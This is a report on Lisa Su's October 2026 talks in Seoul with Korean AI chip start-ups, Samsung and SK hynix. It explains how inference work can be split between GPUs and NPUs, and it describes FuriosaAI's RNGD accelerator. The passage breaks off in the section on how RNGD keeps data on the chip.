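# AMD's October 2026 talks in Seoul with South Korean AI chipmakers

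## The visit of 7 October 2026 and the companies involved

On 7 October 2026 Lisa Su, the chair and chief executive of the American chip designer AMD (Advanced Micro Devices), met South Korean officials, AI start-ups and memory manufacturers in Seoul. In the morning she met Ryu Je-myung, second vice minister at the Ministry of Science and ICT, and then representatives of more than a dozen Korean companies that make AI chips, software and data-centre equipment. They talked about running Korean AI chips alongside AMD's own processors. Later in the day she met the heads of SK hynix and of Samsung Electronics' chip division. The two companies make most of the world's high-speed memory for AI chips.

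AMD said it would open an AI research centre in Korea before the end of the year and hire hundreds of researchers (Hyun, 2026, *AMD to establish AI research center in Korea this year, hire hundreds*, The Korea Times). It also said it would work with Korea on a "reference model", a detailed design that others can copy, for a computer system that combines its processors with Korean ones. After the meeting, AMD announced that it would expand AI computing infrastructure in the country with MangoBoost, one of the start-ups that attended. The ministry collected the companies' proposals and promised to develop them into joint projects. Neither AMD nor the ministry announced an order for a Korean AI chip.

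AMD sells central processing units (CPUs), which run ordinary software in PCs and servers, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw game images and, in their data-centre versions, run AI. *리사 수 AMD 회장 "한국은 AI 핵심 파트너"…투자·협력 확대* (권, 2026) reports that AMD's revenue rose 45% from a year earlier to $13.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $8.5 billion from data-centre products. AMD wants partners partly because it is responding to Nvidia's dominance in AI chips with an open system that other companies can build on, and partly because it has to buy memory and chip manufacturing from other companies.

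### One server and the chips inside it

Most of the terms used in the Seoul talks refer to parts of a server. An example is the server behind an online shop's customer-service assistant. A customer types a question about a late parcel, and an AI model's answer appears a few seconds later.

The CPU, this machine's general-purpose processor, runs the operating system and the shop's software, looks up the order in a database, joins the order details to the customer's question and sends the result to the chip that holds the AI model. A CPU has a fairly small number of powerful cores, each good at working through a long chain of varied instructions. This design suits looking up parcels but is poorly suited to running a language model, because nearly all of the model's work is repeatedly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers.

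The server also has an accelerator, which is any chip that does AI calculations faster than a CPU. The most common kind is the GPU. Engineers first built GPUs for graphics, which requires doing the same simple calculation for millions of pixels at once, and neural networks need much the same arithmetic. A neural processing unit (NPU) is a more specialized accelerator that gives up some of the GPU's flexibility for circuits designed specifically for neural-network calculations.

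In return, they hope to get a lower cost per answer. *리사 수 AMD CEO 7개월 만에 방한…韓 NPU·게이밍과 협력 확대* (권, 2026), a preview of the visit for the news site iNews24, describes the usual division, in which GPUs handle large-scale training and general-purpose calculation, while NPUs are designed to do particular inference calculations with less electricity and money.

Training is the process of creating an AI model. A developer runs enormous amounts of text or images through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its output improves. For a large model, this can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model. The shop's server only does inference. It loads a model that somebody else trained and runs it each time a customer writes in. The Korean NPUs in this report are mostly inference chips, so when AMD and the ministry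 talk about combining processors, they mainly mean in machines like the shop's server and much bigger ones.

A data processing unit (DPU) handles networking and moves data. In a small server the CPU does this itself, but in a busy data centre, receiving, decrypting and forwarding data can take up a lot of the CPU's time. A DPU takes over this work and frees the CPU for other tasks.

The accelerator also needs fast memory. If the shop's model consists of 70 billion numbers of one byte each, then in a simple design the accelerator has to read all 70 gigabytes for every word fragment it produces. Producing 50 fragments a second for a single customer requires reading 3.5 terabytes a second, far more than the ordinary memory modules in most servers can supply. To provide data faster, manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks right beside the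 accelerator, with a very large number of connections between them. HBM4 is the generation now going into AMD's newest accelerators.

AMD designs chips but owns no factories. It sends its designs to foundries, which make chips for other companies. Its main foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Samsung is unusual in having both a memory business and a foundry business, so it appears in this report in two roles.

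A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a written statement that two parties intend to cooperate, and it usually doesn't oblige either of them to buy anything. AMD has signed two relevant MOUs. It signed one with Samsung in March 2026 on HBM4 and other memory (AMD, 2026). It signed the other with the ministry in San Francisco on 23 July, on linking AMD's CPUs and GPUs with Korean NPUs, according to MLex's *South Korea, AMD agree to cooperate on heterogeneous AI computing infrastructure* (2026). Heterogeneous computing means using different kinds of processor together in one system. Servers with a CPU and a GPU already do this, and the Korean proposal is to add NPUs.

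### The morning at the Four Seasons

Su came to Seoul from Taiwan. On Tuesday 6 October she had met TSMC and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn there, as MarketWatch's *AMD's chief executive is planning to invest 'tens of billions'* (2026) recounts. Late that night she landed in Korea by private jet, according to 권 (2026), in *AMD 리사 수, 韓 AI 생태계와 전방위 협력 확대...왜?*, written for ZDNet Korea. (Two reporters with that surname, Kwon in English, covered the visit, one for ZDNet Korea and the other for iNews24.)

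Su had planned to stay two days, but urgent business in Washington cut the visit to one, according to Herald Economy's *AMD 리사 수, 삼성·SK 반도체 수장 연쇄 회동…HBM 동맹 강화* (2026). This is probably why the meeting with the start-ups moved. At the end of September, industry and government sources quoted in The Korea Times' *AMD chief to visit Korea next month* (2026) expected that meeting on 8 October, and expected Su to see the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, at around the same time. 이 (2026), in ETNews' *리사 수 AMD 회장 “'한국 AI 연구센터' 연내 설립…연구원 수백명 채용*, also gives 8 October as the original date and attributes the change to Su's schedule. Su instead met the vice minister, Ryu, on the morning of the 7th at the Four Seasons Hotel in central Seoul.

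Their meeting was an interim review of what the ministry and AMD had agreed in July. The two had held one industry roundtable since then, on 20 August, where they agreed to develop and demonstrate a system with Korean NPUs, according to Money Today's *AMD to Establish First AI Technology Center in Asia in South Korea* (2026). The October meeting differed in that Su met the companies in person.

Hyun names 13 of them. They make quite different things, and only four are chipmakers in the sense of the headline proposal:

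- NPUs: FuriosaAI and HyperAccel, which design chips for data-centre servers, and DEEPX and Mobilint, which work mainly on chips for smaller machines such as cameras, robots and industrial computers.
- Moving data and sharing memory: MangoBoost, which makes DPUs, and Panmnesia, which designs connections that let several processors draw on one pool of memory.
- Storing and finding data: FADU, which makes the controller chips inside solid-state drives, and Dnotitia, which works on databases that retrieve the documents closest in meaning to a question.
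- Software for running AI: Moreh, whose software spreads AI work over many GPUs, AMD's included; Nota AI, which shrinks models so that they fit on smaller chips; and Lablup, whose software shares out a pool of accelerators among many users.
- Cloud services and models: Elice Group, which rents out AI computing, and Upstage, which develops language models.

이 counted 14 companies, but 13 is the better supported number, since Hyun names every company and both ZDNet Korea and MarketWatch give the same total. The fourteenth may be Rebellions, a Korean NPU maker that earlier reports had put on the guest list but that did not come, though this is a guess. MarketWatch places Su's talks at the gaming event she attended that afternoon, while the Korean reporters place them at the Four Seasons in the morning. The Korean version is almost certainly right, because an ETNews photographer took Su's picture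 with Ryu at the Four Seasons.

According to Hyun, the companies at the roundtable discussed integrating AMD's CPUs and GPUs with Korean AI chips, taking part in open software projects such as ROCm, and getting AMD's help to sell Korean chips abroad.

The hardware topic is the same as in the July agreement. An NPU cannot run a server alone because it needs a CPU to prepare its work and collect the results, and in a mixed system it may also need to exchange data with a GPU. 권 of iNews24 writes that, going into the meeting, Korean NPU makers needed software that lets their chips work smoothly with the CPUs and GPUs data centres buy from global suppliers, however much they improved the chips themselves. AMD needed partners to sell into systems that contain several companies' accelerators. Ryu gave the government's view at an AMD event in Seoul on 4 November, as 권 reports. He said that growing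 demand for inference and rising electricity bills make it important to run AI cheaply, and that he thinks the way to do so is to combine the strengths of CPUs, GPUs and NPUs.

ROCm is AMD's open-source software for running AI and other programs on its GPUs, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. Programmers rarely write instructions for a GPU directly. They use software that turns a model's operations into code for the particular chip, and many are tied to Nvidia's by years of habit. Outside companies can read ROCm's code and contribute to it. The attraction is fairly obvious for a software firm such as Moreh but less so for an NPU maker, because software written for AMD's GPUs won't run on another company's chip without a good deal of extra work.

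AMD appeals to start-ups seeking foreign customers because it already sells to data centres all over the world. A Korean NPU included in a design AMD supports might reach customers who would never test it otherwise. Su said that AMD would work closely with Korean firms that have strong technology and help them connect with the global AI industry, but this does not bind AMD to sell or recommend any company's chip. Ryu was also careful, saying he hoped the meeting would be "a starting point".

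### SK hynix, the gamers and the press

After the roundtable, Su met Kwak Noh-jung, chief executive of SK hynix. Herald Economy understood it to be their first meeting in Korea; Su had not met with the company on her previous trip, in March. She then went to Seoul Dragon City, a hotel complex in the Yongsan district, for AMD Gamer Day.

This was the part of the visit that AMD had announced in advance, along with a press session, as The Korea Herald's *AMD CEO to visit S. Korea this week for partnerships* (2026) shows. Su shared the stage with Jack Huynh, who runs AMD's PC and graphics business. 권 (2026) reports in *리사 수 AMD CEO "한국 게이머는 세계 최고…삼성·SK와 3~5년 내다본다* that she told the audience Korea has the most passionate gamers in the world, asked who owned one of AMD's Ryzen processors, and joked that everyone present ought to. The organisers raffled off a processor she had signed. The event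 had little to do with NPUs, but gaming is still a real business for AMD, and Korea is a good market for it.

The press questions began at 3:20 p.m., and most of Su's public remarks on partnership that day came from this session and the event before it. She called semiconductors a "team sport" and said AI moves faster than anything else she has seen in her career, so AMD has to talk to its partners often.

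She also said that AMD is planning three to five years ahead. Korean outlets printed the remark in Korean with slightly different wording. According to iNews24, she said it is important to plan with partners over the next three to five years, not just one, two or three. According to Herald Economy, she is looking for partnerships of three to five years or longer instead of short ones of one to three. The Herald Economy version sounds closer to a promise, but the difference may only be due to translation.

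The context suggests that the three to five years apply to suppliers. Herald Economy follows the quotation with her list of what Korea can offer: system components, wafers, packaging and memory. 권 of ZDNet Korea reports her saying that building a supply chain takes three to five years of planning, and that she had come back after seven months for that reason and not simply to secure memory. In these remarks she made no three-to-five-year commitment to the start-ups she had met that morning, though a reader who saw only the phrase in a headline could easily think she had.

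She praised the start-ups warmly but in fairly general terms. She told the reporters that Korea has talent in its universities, start-ups and large companies, and that some of its start-ups are very innovative in both hardware and software. Some of those she had met that morning wanted to work more closely with AMD on an open AI ecosystem. She named three companies that already work with AMD: Upstage, MangoBoost and Moreh. Upstage had agreed in March to install AMD's Instinct MI355 GPUs for its language models, as AMD (2026) announced.

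Of those three, one develops models, one makes DPUs and one writes software; none makes NPUs. All three are useful to AMD because they buy its GPUs or help other people get more out of them. An NPU maker is a more awkward partner, since its chip does some of the same work as AMD's GPUs and a customer might buy it instead. The only company with its name on a new AMD announcement that day, MangoBoost, was already a partner. So the relationship with the four NPU makers, the new element of the July agreement, was the least developed part of what AMD had to show in October.

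ZDNet Korea reporter 권 took Su's mention of start-ups and universities to mean that AMD wants to go beyond buying components in Korea and work with the country's AI computing industry as a whole. iNews24 reporter 권 thought that connecting AMD's processors with Korean NPUs and software could become a new area of cooperation. These are the reporters' interpretations, not quotations from Su, but they fit what AMD and the ministry had signed in July.

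### Samsung in the evening

Su reached Samsung's offices in Seocho, in southern Seoul, at 4:44 p.m. and left at about eight, after talks and dinner with Jun Young-hyun, who heads the company's chip division. 권 and 황 (2026), in *AMD 리사 수, 삼성서 3시간16분…전영현과 'AI 동맹' 확대 논의[종합]*, give the length of the visit as three hours and 16 minutes. Huynh and AMD's chief technology officer, Joseph Macri, came with her. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, who had dined with Su in March, apparently did not attend, nor did the head of the foundry business.

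The two sides published no account of what they discussed. 권 and 황 report industry speculation that the talks had covered "physical AI", the use of AI in robots and other machines, because AMD had recently agreed to buy World Labs, a start-up in that field, for about $8.2 billion. When reporters asked Su about this as she left, she said the companies would work together in very many areas. Her answer could be read as confirming the speculation, though she would have had little reason to say anything else about a major supplier after a long dinner in its building.

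She flew back to the United States that night. Huynh seemed likely to stay, and he had something to follow up from the morning roundtable. Someone from one of the start-ups told ZDNet Korea that he wanted to see a Korean company's results in optimising AI models for himself on 8 October. Huynh confirmed that he wanted to look at the technology but would not say how many days he was staying.

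## How one AI system can divide work among different chips

AMD and the ministry agreed in July to link Korean NPUs with AMD's CPUs and GPUs, which leaves open what each chip would do. Engineers can divide an AI service among chips in several ways. Most of the research, and most of the products on sale, split each request between two chips, with one processing the customer's prompt and the other producing the answer. Whether this saves anything depends mostly on how much data passes between the chips and how busy each one stays.

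### One request from start to finish

The online shop's assistant uses a model of 70 billion numbers, called weights. Once the CPU has put the prompt together, it splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. In this example, the prompt has 10,000 tokens because it also includes the shop's delivery rules and the conversation so far. Scheduling software on the CPU then picks an accelerator with room for the request and adds it to that accelerator's queue.

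In the first stage, prefill, the accelerator processes all 10,000 tokens together through the model's 80 layers. In each layer, it calculates a "key" and a "value" for every token, two lists of numbers that the model uses to process later tokens. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the accelerator stores them in the KV cache instead of calculating them again. Prefill ends when the accelerator produces the first token of the answer.

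Decode produces the rest one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every token, the accelerator must read all the weights and the whole KV cache, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. It then adds the new token's key and value to the cache. At the end, the CPU turns the tokens back into text and sends the customer the reply.

On a single chip, the KV cache stays in memory between the two stages. If another chip does the decoding, this large cache must first be moved there. *HAWK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the count of numbers in the cache as 2 × tokens × layers × KV heads × numbers per head. The 2 stands for key and value, and KV heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. A model with 80 layers and 8 KV heads of 128 numbers each stores 163,840 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, that is about 328 kilobytes, so the 10,000-token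 prompt leaves a cache of about 3.3 GB. The per-token figure matches the system Park and colleagues built, in which 64 tokens filled 20 MB.

A 400-gigabit-per-second network link would carry the shop's 3.3 GB in about 66 milliseconds, and a 100-gigabit link would take about 262 milliseconds, if nothing else slowed the transfer.

### Why prefill and decode suit different chips

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. Every accelerator has a level at which its calculating circuits and its memory are equally busy. For a hypothetical accelerator that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second and reads 3 terabytes a second, that level is about 333 operations per byte. Memory speed limits how fast it can do work below that level, and calculating speed is the limit above it.

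For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so prefill for the shop's prompt takes about 1.4 quadrillion operations (2 × 70 billion weights × 10,000 tokens). This count leaves out attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, which adds more operations as prompts get longer. Ideally, the chip reads the model's 70 GB (8 bits per weight) once and uses each weight for all 10,000 tokens, which gives an intensity of 20,000 operations per byte. The calculation takes 1.4 seconds at full speed and the reading takes 23 milliseconds, so faster memory would hardly help.

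During decode, the chip reads the same 70 GB to produce one token and performs 140 billion operations, or two per byte. Reading the data still takes 23 milliseconds, while the calculation takes about a seventh of a millisecond, so the computing circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

Real GPUs show a similar but less stark pattern. Park and colleagues profiled one of the main operations in each layer on Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. Its matrix circuits reached 93% utilisation in prefill but at most 36% in decode, while memory use rose from at most 19% to as much as 64%. The GPU's power draw hardly fell from prefill to decode, so the idle circuits still used electricity. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) adds a test of the GPU's large on-chip cache, which holds recently used data. Shrinking the cache sixteenfold raised memory traffic up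 to fourfold in prefill but made little difference to decode.

A chip made only for decode could leave out much of what a GPU contains. *SPAD* (2025) simulated such a chip and compared it with a model of Nvidia's H100. The decode chip was 36% smaller, had a 28% lower power rating, and kept 97% of the H100's decode speed on average. It could be slower than the H100 by a wider margin when it served 256 or more requests at once.

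That weakness comes from batching, the GPU's main defence. If 32 customers are waiting for answers, the chip can read the weights once and use them to produce a token for each customer. It can't share the KV caches, though, because each customer has a different one. For the imaginary accelerator, with every customer on a 10,000-token prompt, the arithmetic works out as follows:

| Customers served together | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, all customers | Tokens per second, each customer | Operations per byte |
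|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 GB | 24 ms | 41 | 41 | 2 |
| 8 | 96 GB | 32 ms | 249 | 31 | 12 |
| 32 | 175 GB | 58 ms | 549 | 17 | 26 |
| 128 | 489 GB | 163 ms | 785 | 6 | 37 |

Serving 32 customers at once produces about 13 times the output of serving one on the same hardware. Beyond that, the need to read each customer's cache limits further gains. However large the batch, the chip would never exceed about 43 operations per byte, far below the 333 needed to keep its processors fully busy. With 500-token prompts, the caches would be 20 times smaller, and 32 customers would together get nearly 1,300 tokens a second. The case for a separate decode chip is therefore strongest when prompts are long or customers need answers too quickly for big batches, and fairly weak for short questions that can wait.

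### Prefill on GPUs and decode on NPUs

Operators separated the two stages before they had different kinds of chips to run them on. *PDD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) names Splitwise and DistServe as early systems that did this within one cluster. When both stages share a machine, a long new prompt can delay answers already under way. Splitting the stages between two groups of identical GPUs is enough to prevent this.

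Park and colleagues at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in Daejeon, South Korea, did the experiment closest to the Seoul proposal. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with prefill on four A100s and decode on four Tenstorrent p150a boards. In the baseline, four more A100s did the decoding. The researchers raised the rate of incoming requests until only 90% met set time limits, then compared the two setups' output at that point.

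The mixed system produced 0.5% fewer tokens per second than the all-GPU one on chatbot requests and 7.9% fewer on summaries. But it produced 1.26 times as many tokens per unit of power on chatbot requests and 1.15 times as many on summaries. It also produced 2.03 times as many tokens per dollar of hardware on chatbot requests and 1.88 times as many on summaries.

These results support the idea, but the power figures need care. They exclude memory because Tenstorrent's monitoring software reports only the processor's power, and the team had to estimate the comparable GPU figure with a simulator. When the team used newer H100s for decoding in the baseline, the power advantage fell to 1.04 times, while the cost advantage rose to 3.46 times. The cost figures compare Tenstorrent's list price of $1,400 a board with market prices for GPUs, including $16,000 for an H100. Ryu, the vice minister, wants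 mixed systems partly because of rising electricity bills, but on this evidence the saving is mainly in the purchase price.

The main difficulty was moving the KV cache from the GPUs to the NPUs, which arrange the same numbers differently in memory. The team first copied the cache through the servers' main memory and rearranged it on arrival, which took 3.8 to 8.9 times as long as a transfer between GPUs by the same route. With this method, the mixed system missed its 90% target even at the lowest request rate. The team then tried sending the data directly into one continuous block of NPU memory, but this filled one of the NPU's eight memory channels, and the program ran out of memory while the other channels still had space. The team solved the problem by rearranging most of the data on the GPU, which has spare memory bandwidth during prefill, and sending it directly to a matching area in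 each channel. For a cache of 2,560 MB, this took only 0.4% longer than a direct transfer between GPUs.

Different chips may also use different number formats. The Tenstorrent boards ran the model at a mixture of precisions, and their scores for summary quality differed from the GPU system's by −2.3% to +3.1%, which is probably harmless. If a chip expects an 8-bit cache and receives a 16-bit one, the data must be converted, and someone then has to check that the answers are still good. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports the problem even between GPUs from different vendors. The system it describes, from the Chinese equipment maker ZTE, includes a module just to reconcile the data.

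Park and colleagues chose Tenstorrent because, to their knowledge, it was the only NPU supplier whose open-source software allowed changes at such a low level. This meant that a Korean institute had to buy foreign NPUs to test the arrangement that Korea wants to promote.

Answer length matters too. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) compared one A100 with a rack of 72 cards from Groq, an American chip start-up, using the small model Llama2-7B. Groq's chips keep the whole model in SRAM, a fast but bulky memory built into the processor. On a 1,600-token prompt, the GPU finished prefill in 0.1 seconds and the Groq rack in 4.1 seconds, partly because Groq's software processed prompt tokens one by one. In decode, the rack needed about 3 milliseconds per token and the GPU 12 to 14. But the rack could serve only one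 request at a time, and above four simultaneous requests the GPU produced more tokens in total.

Usami and colleagues then calculated how a pair would perform, with prefill on the A100 and decode on Groq. They did not run one. The pair answers sooner than the GPU alone if

prompt tokens × transfer time per token < answer tokens × time saved per token.

Over a 25-gigabit link, this means the answer has to be longer than about one-fiftieth of the prompt. At 100 gigabits, the threshold falls to between a 170th and a 200th. If an NPU saved the shop 5 milliseconds on each token, the time saved would make up for the 262-millisecond transfer after 53 tokens, or about two sentences. If the request were to sort a long document into one of three categories, the answer would be too short to make up for the transfer. The calculation covers only speed and leaves out the cost of 72 cards compared with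 one GPU.

*When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026), which simulates NPU systems, reports that splitting reduced throughput for every model when prompts were no longer than answers, because the machines reserved for prefill had little to do. This doesn't contradict the result from Usami and colleagues, who measure how long one customer waits rather than the total output of a group of machines. Splitting raised throughput in the simulation when prompts were much longer than answers. With such prompts, a version that also put two parts of each layer on separate chips raised throughput by 1.05 to 1.92 times across eight models. Its average gain stayed between 1.5 and 1.8 times until prompts were 500 times as long as answers, then dropped to 1.27 times when they were 1,000 times as long, because the decode chips had too little to do.

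This makes buying hardware difficult, because the buyer fixes the ratio of GPUs to NPUs at purchase and customers change their habits afterwards. If the shop's assistant starts to write long explanations, the decode chips become the bottleneck and the GPUs sit idle. The GPUs can switch to decoding, but if prefill becomes the bottleneck, an NPU that is poor at prefill can't help much.

Memory size can cause the same imbalance. *Cronus* (2025) describes a setup with unequal GPUs in which the weaker one does the decoding. Its memory limits how many KV caches it can hold, so it can't keep up, and the stronger GPU is periodically idle. In the shop's case, a decode machine with 96 GB of memory would have 26 GB left after loading the weights, enough for the KV caches of seven customers with 10,000-token prompts.

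Chips other than GPUs also vary widely in how well they handle decode. Wang and colleagues, from the Chinese company Infinigence-AI and three universities, tested systems from five unnamed vendors against a server with eight H100s. They used prompts of 64,000 tokens, most of them already cached, and answers of 512 tokens. One vendor's system reached 81% of the H100 server's speed in prefill and 210% in decode, so it would pair very well with a GPU. Another reached 25% in prefill and 3.5% in decode. Only two of the five compared better with the H100 server in decode than in prefill. The tests used two different models, which makes the vendors hard to rank, but the spread is far too wide for the difference in models to explain.

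The same team tried placing the two stages in different data centres, joined by ordinary long-distance links. For short answers, moving the cache took 1 to 20 seconds and made up 43% to 56% of the total wait. To reduce this delay, the team began decoding on a few chips next to the prefill machines and switched to the distant site once the cache had arrived there. Using H100s for prefill and H200s, which have faster memory, for decode gave up to 37.5% better performance for the money than a single data centre with one type of GPU. The H100 and H200 are both Nvidia GPUs, so the figure does not apply to NPUs.

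### Dividing by model, by draft or by request

Other ways of dividing the work send much less data between chips. One is to run small models on NPUs and large ones on GPUs. In the shop, a model with 8 billion weights could recognise a message about a late parcel and fetch a standard answer, while only complicated complaints would go to the 70-billion-weight model. Only the text has to move between chips, which is some tens of kilobytes for a 10,000-token prompt. The smaller model needs only 8 GB of memory, so a modest NPU can hold it and have memory left over.

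This works as long as the small model can handle most requests. If it fails on one and passes it to the large model, the shop pays for both attempts and the customer waits longer. When a conversation moves to the large model partway through, that model also has to run prefill on everything so far, since it can't use the small model's KV cache. And if customers' questions get harder over the year, the NPUs will be idle more often while the GPUs approach capacity.

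Speculative decoding uses a small model and a large model to generate a single answer. The small model quickly drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it would process a short prompt. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, replaces that token and sends the position back to the small model. With the right checking rule, the answer is the same as the large model's own. One reading of the large model's 70 GB of weights can therefore yield several tokens.

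The number of tokens each pass yields depends on how often the models agree. With drafts of four tokens and an 80% chance of agreement on each, a pass yields 3.4 tokens on average. At 40% it yields 1.6, and the time spent on drafting and communication can easily cancel that gain. Each chip keeps its own KV cache, so only the draft tokens and corrections cross the link, but they do so in every round, which makes the link's delay matter more than its capacity. Large batches also reduce the benefit, because the method uses computing circuits that would otherwise be waiting for memory, and a large batch leaves fewer of them idle.

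The simplest arrangement sends each whole request to whichever machine suits it. Long answers that a customer is waiting for might go to a fast decode system, and overnight summaries to GPUs in large batches. Usami and colleagues propose using their inequality to choose the machine, together with the current load on the chips and the network. Only the request has to move, unless a later question in the same conversation goes to a different machine. Then the system must either move the cache to the new machine or repeat the prefill there.

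Cerebras (2026), an American maker of very large AI chips, announced a split system in March. It wrote that splitting is ideal for large, stable workloads, but that most customers have a mixture of requests for which running both stages on one machine is still ideal. It expected those customers to want both arrangements and a way to choose between them.

### Pairings already on the market

Nvidia, Amazon and AMD have all announced systems that add a different kind of chip for decode. The added chips get their speed from SRAM, which limits how much of a model each can hold.

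Nvidia licensed Groq's technology for $20 billion, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode*. Nvidia announced that the resulting product, Groq 3 LPX, was in full production by August 2026. It lists each 256-chip rack as having 128 GB of SRAM and a combined read speed of 40,000 terabytes a second. That is fast enough for almost any use, but the memory can't quite hold two copies of the shop's model. Nvidia had earlier shown the Rubin CPX, a chip for processing prompts. StorageReview concludes that LPX grew out of that plan and shifted its focus from prompts to decode.

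Nvidia describes three ways to pair LPX with its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of GPUs. In the first, the GPUs do the prefill and hand over the KV cache once per turn of the conversation. In the second, LPX drafts tokens and a large model on the GPUs checks them. In the third, the two racks share each step of decode. The GPUs calculate attention and keep the KV cache in their much larger memory, while LPX runs the feed-forward layers, which contain most of a model's weights.

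The cache then never moves, but the racks have to exchange intermediate results while they generate each token. For a model shaped like the shop's, each message would be only about 16 kilobytes, but each token would need 80 round trips. Assuming 10 microseconds per round trip, that would take 0.8 milliseconds. A customer who receives 400 tokens a second gets one every 2.5 milliseconds, so the racks would spend nearly a third of that time waiting for messages. One company that designs both racks and the link between them could plausibly do this, but it would be much harder for AMD and a Korean start-up.

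Nvidia says the combined racks deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of its older GB200 NVL72 GPU system at that speed, on models with more than a trillion weights. That figure includes gains from both the newer GPUs and LPX. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured LPX by itself running the 31-billion-weight model Gemma 4, and found a median of 3,431 tokens a second with 100,000-token prompts. For a two-trillion-weight model on the combined racks, Nvidia has published only a projection.

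Amazon's design uses its own Trainium chips for prefill and Cerebras' CS-3 machines for decode, connected by Amazon's data-centre network. Each CS-3 contains a processor the size of a silicon wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM readable at 21,000 terabytes a second, according to Cerebras' *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026). The companies expected five times as much high-speed output from the same amount of hardware. When Amazon (2026) announced the service on 13 March, it planned to launch within a couple of months. In mid-November Cerebras still listed Amazon Web Services as an early-access partner for split inference, which suggests that split inference took longer. Amazon is also developing its own alternative. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that it has entered the low-latency market with a chip called Trainium3SR.

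AMD has a partner for decode too, Cerebras. On 23 July, the day it signed the memorandum with the Korean ministry, AMD announced that it would combine Helios, its rack-sized AI system, with Cerebras' processors. Based on modelling, it forecast up to five times as many tokens per second per watt. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reports a measured result from a live service. On 14 November, throughput per megawatt on the open model GPT-OSS-120B rose fivefold with AMD Instinct GPUs doing the prefill and Cerebras CS-3s doing the decode. Talpade doesn't specify whether the GPUs were in Helios racks.

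Both fivefold figures compare the pair with Cerebras machines working alone. The CS-3s had been spending much of their capacity on prompts, which GPUs process well, and removing that work freed them to decode. This is strong evidence that a fast decode chip benefits from having a GPU beside it, but it doesn't show how much a data centre full of AMD GPUs would gain by adding a CS-3 or an NPU. The SRAM machines also get expensive as models grow, because a model with trillions of weights has to be spread across many 44 GB wafers, as Chieng (2026) explains in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*.

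Cerebras is working with Nvidia as well as AMD. On 1 December Nvidia announced a multiyear collaboration that pairs its GB300 racks with the same CS-3 machines, and said installation in customers' data centres had begun.

AMD has already chosen Cerebras to handle decoding alongside its GPUs, at least at the expensive end of the market, in a system it describes as meant for customers who need the fastest answers. Korean NPU makers could still compete to provide cheaper decoding at ordinary speeds, which is closer to what Ryu says he wants. The best evidence for this approach so far is the Daejeon experiment, which halved the hardware cost per token but used neither Korean NPUs nor AMD GPUs.

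## The Korean AI chips AMD might work with

There is more evidence about FuriosaAI than about the other three NPU makers at the roundtable, because it has a chip in volume production, several named customers and published tests against GPUs. Rebellions did not attend, but it makes a larger data-centre chip than FuriosaAI's and is a useful comparison.

### FuriosaAI's RNGD

RNGD (pronounced "renegade") is FuriosaAI's second-generation accelerator, a card that plugs into a server's standard PCIe expansion slot. FuriosaAI's *Furiosa RNGD PCIe Card* lists 48 GB of HBM3 with a read speed of 1.5 terabytes a second, and another 256 MB of SRAM on the chip. The card peaks at 512 trillion operations a second in FP8, an 8-bit number format. It is rated at 180 watts, low enough for air cooling. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *TCP*, gave 150 watts for the chip, so the rating rose by a fifth before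 the card went on sale.

FuriosaAI also sells a server with eight of these cards. Its datasheet, *Turnkey AI inference you can own today*, lists 384 GB of accelerator memory, a combined read speed of 12 terabytes a second, a power rating of 3 kilowatts and two AMD EPYC processors as the CPUs. A Korean NPU therefore already works with AMD CPUs in a product on sale. The harder part of what AMD and the ministry agreed in July is adding AMD's GPUs.

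TSMC has been making RNGD in volume on a 5-nanometre process since January 2026. FuriosaAI expects to produce 20,000 cards this year and plans more than 40,000 for 2027, according to the announcement *FuriosaAI Secures $620 Million Series D* on Design & Reuse. Some of these cards may not have buyers yet.

The named customers are nearly all Korean. Kwon (2026) reported in September, in *퓨리오사AI, 싱가포르 법인 설립…RNGD 아태 공략 본격화*, that Samsung SDS and LG AI Research were using RNGD in commercial services. Samsung SDS, an IT services company, rents out the chips through the cloud. The web portal Daum uses them to write AI overviews for its search results, according to FuriosaAI's *Furiosa RNGD powers AI-generated overviews for millions of users on Daum*.

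Upstage also runs live services on RNGD, and in March it agreed to install AMD's MI355 GPUs. It may well use the two chips for separate jobs rather than together in a mixed system, but it is an obvious place to try one.

On 29 October, three weeks after Su's visit, FuriosaAI announced that it had raised $620 million at a valuation of about $2.9 billion. That is roughly four times its valuation in July 2025 (Peddie 2026, *FuriosaAI raises $620 million for RNGD*). South Korea's National Growth Fund, which has a public mandate to build up the country's AI chip industry, put in $280 million, or 45% of the total. International investors, including Cisco's investment arm, contributed $110 million.

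Part of the money will pay for a third-generation chip that FuriosaAI is developing with the American company Broadcom. Converge Digest's *FuriosaAI taps Broadcom for rack scale AI inference architecture* describes a plan for a 2-nanometre processor with HBM4 or its successor HBM4E, in a system that fills a rack. That would bring FuriosaAI closer to AMD's Helios business. The new chip might also make a joint design based on RNGD out of date fairly soon.

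### How RNGD keeps data on the chip

Fetching a number from memory usually takes far more energy than multiplying it, so much of RNGD's design aims to avoid fetching the same number twice.

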